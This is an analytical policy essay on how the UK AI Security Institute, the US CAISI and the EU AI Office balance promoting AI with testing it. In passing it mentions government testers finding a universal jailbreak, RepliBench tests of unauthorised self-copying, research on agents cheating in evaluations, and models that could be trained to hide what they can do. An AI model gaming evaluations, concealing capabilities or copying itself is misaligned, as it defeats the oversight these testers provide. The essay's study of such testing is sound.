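In the February press release, Kyle made the decision on bias sound like a change. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, he said the new name better reflected priorities that the team had "always focussed on". He was roughly right about emphasis, because the institute's early tests had mostly concerned weapons, cyberattacks and AI agents. But the founding paper had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms to investigate. It had not mentioned freedom of speech, so Kyle was also ruling out a subject that the institute had not been formally asked to study.

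Kyle may have had an American audience in mind. The UK and the US had just refused to sign an agreement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, as Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* noted. On the day of Kyle's announcement, the US vice president, JD Vance, used the same Munich conference to accuse European governments of suppressing free speech. This timing doesn't prove that Kyle changed the remit to please Washington.

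The new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry). One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said he had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He probably had Chinese models in mind, since he credited American companies with leading the way on security.

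Kyle kept loss of control in the institute's remit, although a narrow definition of security might have excluded it. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned that dangers could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

None of these changes gave AISI the task of promoting innovation, but ministers cited innovation when explaining why AISI exists. Kyle opened his written statement with a plan to build one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation, then argued that "none of that is possible" without reducing the risks.

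The argument that adoption depends on safety gives ministers who accept it a reason to pay for thorough testing, but it can also put pressure on the tester. Ministers also expected AISI to raise public confidence in AI, which a tester cannot promise to do. If AISI finds that a popular model is easy to misuse, an honest report should lower confidence in that model, at least until the developer fixes the problem.

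### The agreement with Anthropic

On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, to share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research. Ministers hoped to make similar agreements with other leading companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies and that his company would continue to work closely with AISI on evaluating models.

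The Sovereign AI unit, a new team in the same department as AISI, negotiated the agreement; AISI did not. But as minister, Kyle was responsible for both teams, so he was seeking Anthropic's help with growth while overseeing the scientists who looked for flaws in its models.

Suppose AISI had discovered, shortly before launching a joint project with Anthropic, that users could easily get Claude to help with a biological weapon. Its scientists would have had good reason to tell Anthropic, which would have wanted to fix the problem. The conflict would have been over publication, because a blunt public report would have embarrassed both the minister and the company. Pressure to avoid that embarrassment would have affected only what the public learned from the testing.

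Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, argued that evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". She was mainly concerned about military use, warning that AI models can leak sensitive training data and have security weaknesses that are hard to patch. Superficial tests carried out in the name of security could therefore, she argued, lead to systems being approved for defence use before they were ready. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these risks.

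In a letter written ten days after the announcement, Kyle described a more limited defence role than Khlaaf had feared. AISI and the defence laboratory would assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of AI, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and military uses, which is different from certifying AI for the armed forces. Her argument about industry partnerships doesn't depend on the military question, though, and the government has since formed more of these partnerships.

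The largest is in biosecurity. In October 2026 the government announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Credits cost a company less to provide than their face value. Even so, the lab may come to rely on two companies whose models AISI tests, and ministers will not want to lose their support.

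AISI has also expanded its own partnership with Google DeepMind under a research agreement. The agreement may give AISI's scientists technical knowledge they could not get by testing a finished model, but it also gives AISI another reason to stay on good terms with the company. The government's agreement with Anthropic did not stop government testers from finding serious faults, some of which the company itself has described.

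### Did the work change?

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the company's safeguards on many different requests. Anthropic redesigned part of its defences in response. OpenAI said the same month that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document released with the model, also credited AISI with testing it.

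These are good signs, since the developers changed their products after AISI's warnings. But companies choose what to put in their blog posts and system cards, so these documents are better evidence of whether AISI had access than of everything it found. If AISI had urged a company to delay a model and the company had refused, neither would have had much reason to publicise the disagreement.

AISI also publishes results that don't depend on a developer's permission. It compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models and found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Kyle asked for this kind of work when he told AISI to test open and closed models from anywhere. The results can help people defending computer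 networks estimate how soon attackers will be able to download a model with a given hacking ability.

Research on loss of control also continued. In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills that an AI system would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining money and computing power. The best models could do many of the individual tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves. AISI must have begun this work before the renaming, so it is weak evidence that the new remit protected such research. Later projects are better evidence. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. AISI leads the programme, and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, was helping to pay for it.

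In February 2025 Kyle described loss-of-control risks as a matter for the future, but by October 2026 they had become more prominent in government policy. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working on how the state should respond when AI agents cause a serious incident. Such an incident could spread faster and further than those governments usually prepare for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

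AISI also continued to study social effects after the renaming. In December 2025 it published a study of AI persuasion in *Science*, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Research on persuasion probably survived the change of remit because governments can treat persuasion as a security problem, for example when a hostile state tries to influence an election. Discrimination against job applicants is harder to present as a security problem.

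Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, defended the new name by saying that the institute had focused on security from the start. Its work on weapons, hacking and loss of control supports his claim. Kyle's promise has held up well on those subjects, but not on bias, which he removed from the institute's work in the same announcement.

### Who took over the work on bias?

Kyle told MPs that his own department would handle bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are reliable and fair enough to use. These programmes could help employers who want to buy fair software, but they don't obviously replace a government team that tests the leading models for bias and publishes the results, including those that developers would prefer not to disclose.

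In July 2026 the government abolished the department to which Kyle had assigned this work. Two months later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law on AI harms as "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates the regulators. The committee of MPs and peers found that the government had concentrated on growth, although it had taken important steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security. The committee was particularly concerned about harm to Black and minority ethnic people.

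AISI would have caught only some of these harms even with its original remit. The committee's examples include systems that profile prisoners, flag workers for disciplinary action and recognise faces in public places. Many such systems are specialised products, and whether they do harm depends heavily on how a prison, employer or police force uses them. An institute that tests frontier models before release would probably never examine them. But it could check whether a general-purpose model gives worse answers to some groups than to others, and developers could then fix this before thousands of organisations built products on the model.

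The growth agenda is one possible reason for leaving bias out. Another is that an institute with limited staff has to choose, and ministers may have thought a biological attack would do far more damage than biased answers. That order of priorities is defensible, but it would have been easier to defend if Kyle had given the dropped work to a team with comparable access to the models.

### Money and staff

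AISI had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and, according to Narayan, the AI minister, more than 100 in October 2026. Later that month the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new systems and develop technical standards. That is more than the £100 million with which Sunak launched the original taskforce. Spread over three years, the new money would come to £40 million a year.

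The Treasury justified the money partly as a way to promote growth. It argued that Britain would gain economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand the new threats, and that better security would give investors the confidence to build in the UK. Similar arguments about growth have put British regulators under pressure to be less cautious, but here they helped to fund security work. Their effect seems to depend on whether a minister regards a body's work as a burden on business or a service to it. A testing institute is easier to regard as a service if it cannot fine anyone or block a product.

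The same package gave £60 million more to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests public money in British AI companies. This creates little conflict with AISI's testing now because, as Smith points out, the UK has no developer of its own whose general-purpose models rival the American and Chinese ones. If the fund helped to create one, the government would own part of a company whose models its own institute was testing.

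### An institute without a statute

No Act of Parliament created AISI or fixes its remit. That is why Kyle could write "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute" and tell its staff which models to test. Parliament received his written statement ten days after the public announcement, and MPs did not have to approve the changes. A future minister could just as easily restore the work on bias or remove the work on loss of control.

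AISI's scientists have no legal powers over developers, and they work inside a government department. They can speak frankly about their evidence to colleagues in the security services, but they lack the legal protections that would help the head of an independent regulator resist a minister. The law gives them no guaranteed budget and no right to publish against a minister's wishes.

AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 brought it closer to the centre of government, although in October its website still described it as a directorate of the old technology department. A new AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister, and Narayan attends Cabinet. But the move did not separate promoting AI from protecting against its risks, because Narayan, who speaks for the government on AISI, also says he is determined to keep the UK "at the forefront of AI innovation".

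This arrangement has some merit. When American officials asked developers to withhold models from AISI in the autumn of 2026, British ministers raised the matter with the companies and the US government at a gathering of AI developers in Scotland hosted by the King, and at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. An independent institute without legal powers might have found it harder to get such help. It would have needed the help less if it had a legal right to test the models, though enforcing that right against an American company backed by Washington could still have been difficult.

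### The testing law that never came

Labour promised such a right before it took office. Its 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the promise in vaguer terms. In November 2024 Kyle said the planned law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. These changes would have dealt with two of the institute's main weaknesses.

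The government never introduced the bill. In February 2025, the same month as the new name and the Anthropic agreement, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to align with the Trump administration, which opposed strict AI rules. If the report was right, the wish to keep good relations with Washington and attract AI companies affected AISI much more through the delay than through the renaming, since the renaming changed a few research topics while the delay left AISI dependent on the companies' consent.

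By the autumn of 2026 the government was under more pressure to legislate. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, over what he called the failure of AI companies to act responsibly, and reports of AI agents attacking government systems in Australia, the US and Canada. At Labour's party conference, Narayan nonetheless refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, because the country lacked the energy and data centres and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal.

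John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains a model on copyrighted material without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is not a ban on training. Narayan also missed the more immediate problem that British law on training does nothing to stop a company from training a dangerous model in California and selling it in Britain. Most of the models AISI tests are trained in California and sold in Britain.

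### New powers through a cyber security bill

Narayan's tone had changed by 12 October, when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He chose the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament and aims to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The government considered using it to require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses, and to reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human oversight. The government tabled its amendment a week later.

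According to Telecompaper, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith sees a much wider power over AI companies worldwide. On her reading, if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the law. Both descriptions could be accurate, because ministers may initially intend to use a broad power narrowly. The amendment's reach will depend largely on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act.

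Smith also objects to the procedure, because the government tabled the clause at the last main stage for amendments and left Parliament about a day for serious debate. She fears that the new powers will make developers slower to release models in Britain, and that this will hurt British companies and network defenders, who depend on foreign AI. Her worry is reasonable because the limits of the power are unclear. Clear rules on which developers it covers and what they must do would reduce the problem, but the government plans to consult on those details later.

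Even on the wide reading, the Bill would not replace the testing law that Labour promised. It deals with risks to essential services, so it may not cover a chatbot that gives a member of the public dangerous advice about chemicals. A power that applies only once an energy company uses a model may also come too late for testing before release. AISI might use its expertise to help the government apply the new powers, but its ordinary access to unreleased models would still depend on the companies that develop them. In November a committee of MPs called for a separate AI regulator.

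The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November. Four days later, the Bill was still going through Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

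## The US AI Safety Institute becomes a center for standards and innovation

The US AI Safety Institute, like AISI, had no statute of its own. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 to carry out tasks from an executive order President Joe Biden had signed the month before, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). President Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office, as The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* notes. The institute continued to operate, but no law stopped a Commerce Secretary from giving it a new mission. Howard Lutnick did so by press release on 3 June 2025.

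### The mission, clause by clause

Lutnick gave the renamed office, CAISI, six tasks.

| Task since June 2025 | Before June 2025 | Promotion or protection |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidance on security and help industry develop voluntary standards | Inherited, but the earlier work covered safety more broadly | Both |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and test for national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks" | Inherited, but narrower | Protection |
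| Assess American and adversary models, the adoption of foreign models and the state of international competition | New | Mostly promotion |
| Look for backdoors, other security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models | New as a separate task | Protection |
| Coordinate testing with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Inherited | Mostly protection |
| Guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and secure US dominance of international standards | Inherited as international work, with a new purpose | Promotion |

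Voluntary standards serve both aims. A shared way to measure a model's security protects customers and spares developers a different test for each customer. The 2024 goals included advancing the science of AI safety and spreading safe practices, but the word "safety" does not appear in any of the six tasks.

The focus on "demonstrable risks" could be a sensible rule for a small office, because testers can measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack. It could also be a reason to ignore dangers nobody has seen yet, such as a model escaping human control. The wording allows either reading because it lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons only as examples. NIST currently features research by the center on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, so the center's work extends beyond weapons and hacking.

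The search for backdoors, meaning hidden ways to control or misuse a system, covers only adversaries' models. But the US Department of Commerce also promised in 2025 to look for vulnerabilities in "systems developed in the U.S. and abroad".

The promotional tasks are mostly about competition with other countries. In May 2024 the Commerce Department wanted "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules for AI. A year later the aim was for the United States to dominate the standards. Suppose the EU's AI Office restricts an American model for helping users write malware, and CAISI's own tests have found the same fault. CAISI could decide that the restriction is necessary and stay silent. But its mission includes defending American technology abroad, so its officials would face an awkward choice between acting on their own test results and protecting American exports.

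Lutnick complained that governments had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute never had the power to limit anyone. Its supporters had also cited innovation in its favor, and the department's 2024 press release included the line "Safety fosters innovation". In his 2025 statement, Lutnick kept the goal of innovation but treated regulation as the obstacle to it.

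CAISSI's mission still has the six tasks set out in 2025, although the center's fortunes changed a great deal in 2026. NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI" in the text and now refers to its staff in general instead of naming its Information Technology Laboratory.

### The director removed in April

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. However, a Commerce official said the department had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still going through the hiring process, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

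MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted once it realized Burns had worked for Anthropic. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and that the administration had responded by designating the company a supply chain risk.

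An innovation mandate doesn't explain well why Burns was replaced, since a director who knew two of the leading developers from the inside would have suited an office meant to be industry's main contact in government. Officials might have worried about a conflict of interest, but the reported objection was to one company that had quarreled with the administration. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

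### Testing agreements and a missing web page

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers could measure what a model would do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

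CAISI inherited August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST did not explain which terms changed.

The new agreements are the best evidence that an industry-friendly mandate can widen access, but the evidence isn't strong. Three more large developers signed after the office became industry's point of contact, but Anthropic and OpenAI had signed when it was still a safety institute. By May 2026 developers also had another reason to cooperate. Anthropic's Mythos model had found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws, and national security officials were pressing for tests of such models before release.

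The announcement disappeared within a week. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that on 11 May the link led to an error message and later to the center's home page. According to The Next Web, CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why. The deletion did not in itself cancel the agreements.

At the time, Commerce officials were fighting national security aides over a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger role in evaluating models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) quotes one person calling the dispute a "knife fight." The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, wanted a large evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials replied that companies would be less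 willing to cooperate with spy agencies and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. A third group of aides opposed any rules that might slow American companies.

Rivalry is a plausible reason for the deletion, because a public list of testing partners strengthened Commerce's claim to the work. But the timing is the only evidence that rivalry was the reason.

### The June executive order

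Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May that would have given CAISI a formal mandate and created a framework for evaluating models before release. He cancelled the ceremony at the last minute, saying he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Silicon Valley's allies inside the administration had lobbied against the order. In this case, the goal of promoting American AI did defeat a plan for more oversight, but the decision was the president's, and CAISI lost the formal mandate it would have received.

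On 2 June Trump signed a different order, number 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days to develop a classified way to measure a model's hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models exceed it.

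A participating developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, some of whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order bars using these provisions to create a compulsory license.

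The order does not name CAISI. The agencies in charge must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, but the NSA's director does not have to consult either of them before making a decision about a particular model. The new process covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not compete with CAISI's work on biological and chemical risks.

The order has its own innovation mandate. It commits the government to promoting "AI innovation and security" together and opposes "overly burdensome regulation". This helps explain why the scheme is voluntary, but not why the NSA replaced CAISI at the center of it, since either office could have run a voluntary scheme.

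A security agency may be less inclined than the Commerce Department to protect a company's sales, but its decisions are harder to check. The NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. Liu wants the standards assessed by government-funded research centers that do not depend on developers' money.

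### The order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The instruction came amid fears that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models for the government's own use, according to Gizmodo's summary. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

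Secrecy has an obvious justification, because attackers could learn from a detailed report on a model's hacking skills which model to use and for what. Rivalry may also have contributed. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Cairncross then helped to silence the office whose work the order overlapped with.

There is little sign that AI companies wanted the reports to stop. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier. In a letter of 26 June, *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that published research helped American developers and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He was defending openness on the grounds of innovation and competition, which critics had expected to make CAISI less open.

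The pause did not cover everything, since NIST's website has CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, said in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad a description of the whole period since June, although the center may have published less after the GLM-5.2 assessment.

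Chinese models were already prominent in CAISI's public work before the pause. Budd's letter cites two CAISI evaluations, from September 2025 and May 2026, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These evaluations included American models only for comparison. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models whose results are not public.

The center's mission and its dependence on American developers' consent could both explain the difference. Those developers would probably object if CAISI published unfixed weaknesses in their unreleased models. Secrecy alone is the weakest explanation, because a developer can repair or withdraw a closed model, while attackers who have downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep using it whatever the assessment reveals. If CAISI assessed an American open-weight model and published its faults, that would suggest that access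 mattered more than nationality.

None of this shows that the center tests American models less strictly. It can report faults to developers privately, and NIST says the agreements lead to voluntary improvements. According to Transformer, however, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable in the summer of 2026 listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have found some that were too sensitive to publish, and developers decide what to include in these documents.

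### Decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organizations, which used it to look for security flaws. In the second week of June, Anthropic released a public version with more safeguards. Within days, Lutnick imposed export controls on the company, and Anthropic took its Fable and Mythos models offline. Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, called the government's action unprecedented.

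The controls in effect created a licensing regime that could later affect other developers, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any intent to create one. Lutnick did not break the order, because he used a separate power over exports, but developers could no longer assume that they would face only a voluntary scheme.

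CAISI had only a small part in this. It seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. He then held technical meetings with the company. Transformer concluded that a contest among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders decided the outcome, and that the center's evaluations had little influence. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, who had no direct responsibility for testing AI. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access, and the models returned to the market.

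The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and CAISI was again on the edge of the decision.

The administration had promised to free AI companies from regulation, but it forced Anthropic, a leading American developer, to withdraw its best models. Security may have been the only reason. Personal politics may also have played a part, since the administration had quarreled with Anthropic before, and Axios reported that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, openly disdained the company. The delay to GPT-5.6 is some evidence against that explanation, because it shows that Anthropic was not the only company to face restrictions.

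These cases provide very little evidence about whether CAISI's mandate made its advice more lenient, because the advice is not public and the decision-makers apparently gave it little attention.

### An unpublished framework

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The Commerce Department took part, but CAISI was not on the list of participants, according to NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*. Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in office for only three weeks, became acting head. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not filled the post permanently by November.

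A White House official told Stanciuc (2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) that the agencies named in the June order finished their voluntary framework by its deadline. The White House announced this on 3 August but did not release the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

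Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because developers who knew them could train a model to do well on them or to hide what it can do. That reason doesn't apply to the start date or the division of work between agencies. Transformer reported in July that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, but without the document, outsiders can't check whether it got one.

### A new name and a White House task force

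On 29 September, the date of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed the order that gave CAISSI its present name. He also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still using the term "AI" in December.

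CAISSI's mission still concerns commercial systems of the kind that CAISI tested, so its name now suggests a more dramatic job than it has.

Five days after the renaming order, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The task force reports to Trump and Wiles. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists other members from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It lists none from the Commerce Department, though the list may not be complete.

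Trump gave the task force a mandate both to maintain America's world lead in the technology and to protect the interests of all Americans. Unlike CAISI, the task force has direct access to the president when those goals conflict. The choice of Clayton also gave the intelligence agencies some of the influence that security officials had sought in the spring.

In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. So few reports on American models are public that outsiders would struggle to notice such changes.

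An informal reporting line is harder to examine than a formal one. When British ministers steered the CMA, they published their instructions and required the CMA to report each year on how it had applied them. CAISI's staff may now have two sets of superiors, and nobody outside the government knows which would prevail if a test result embarrassed an important company.

### Ten or fifteen million dollars

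The center receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. Transformer reports about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the center can spend over two years. By either figure, the British institute has several times as much money, and it has more than three times the staff.

Transformer reported that many people nevertheless considered CAISI's staff some of the best technical experts in Washington. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. A small expert team can find a serious flaw, but it can't test every important model thoroughly, and it has little time to argue with other agencies about who should do the testing.

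In June, no federal agency or AI company had a legal duty to listen to the center. This was its main problem, and money would not have solved it. Members of Congress have proposed giving it a larger budget and a basis in law.

### Which causes matter most

The innovation mandate explains the promotional tasks in the center's mission, some of its attention to Chinese models and perhaps part of its success in signing agreements. The wider policy of promoting AI explains why Trump cancelled the May order and why the June scheme was voluntary. CAISI made neither decision, but both affected how much oversight American developers faced.

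Rivalry between offices and a sincere fear of hacking explain more of the center's loss of influence than the mandate does, and hostility to Anthropic explains the change of director in April. The mandate is a poor explanation because an administration that wanted above all to please AI companies would have had good reason to build up the office that served as their point of contact, as OpenAI was asking it to do. Instead, the administration gave security agencies the leading role and restricted the products of two American developers.

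The mandate could still have harmed the center indirectly, because an office charged with promoting American technology may seem like the wrong place for tests that could keep an American product off the market. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety. Cairncross or Bessent could have used this argument, but there is no evidence that either did.

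The White House could have removed the center's director, deleted its web page and stopped its reports just as easily in 2026 if the center had still been the US AI Safety Institute with its original mission. A basis in law and a secure budget would have made some of these things harder.

The Associated Press found that some people welcome the center's move towards the White House because it could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some force, because in the summer CAISI had evidence about Anthropic's models but little influence with the people deciding what to do about them. Direct access to the White House might have changed that. The British institute moved closer to its prime minister in July 2026 and received more money in October, although it was already better funded than CAISI.

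Congress has to approve any budget increase a president requests. In August, members began asking why the center's reports had stopped, and they may be reluctant to pay more for work they cannot see.

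## The European AI Office as promoter and enforcer

The European AI Office has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. It can demand access to a frontier model, and developers that refuse risk a fine. It has also been tasked with promoting AI since the European Commission, the EU's executive, created it on 24 January 2024, about six months before the AI Act came into force. According to the National Law Review, its tasks included supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI. *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (Munch, 2024) describes the Office as part of a wider effort both to foster AI and to protect the public interest.

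### One chain of command

Hunton's *European Commission to Establish AI Office* explains that the Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, rather than a separate agency, and works under that department's annual management plan. In June 2024 the Commission divided the Office into five units. One works on AI safety and another on regulation and compliance, while the other three deal with innovation policy, research and robotics, and socially useful applications of AI. A single director, at first Lucilla Sioli, led all five. The director answers to the head of DG CONNECT and to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, who belongs to a college of 27 commissioners under Ursula von der Leyen.

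At the European AI Office, an official who wants to restrict a model has the same boss as a colleague who wants European companies to use it. In one week of November 2026, the Office briefed an advisory forum on both its enforcement and its innovation work, the Apply AI Summit encouraged businesses to adopt AI, and the Commission told member states how it was helping small firms expand their use of European AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

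### Powers over models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it entrusts this enforcement to the Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the four main enforcement powers.

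| Article | Power | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Used since 24 August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None announced |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply or reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

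A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine developers for breaking the main rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before it orders a measure under Article 93, it will usually hold talks with the developer, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. These talks resemble the CMA's negotiations with Meta, except that the Office can order a recall if they fail.

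The Office has few people to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), whereas AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September.

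In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several research and campaign groups point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, such as reported evaluation results. An office that can't repeat a developer's tests has to judge the developer's paperwork. It is unclear whether the promotional units compete with the evaluators for posts, so the shortage of evaluators may have nothing to do with the innovation mandate.

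### The Commission proposes a delay

Normally only the Commission can propose EU laws, so it can propose loosening rules that it also helps to enforce. In November 2025 it proposed a bill to amend the AI Act. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the rules on high-risk systems were due to apply. High-risk systems include certain AI tools for hiring, education, critical infrastructure and policing, as well as AI used for safety functions in products such as medical devices.

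| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
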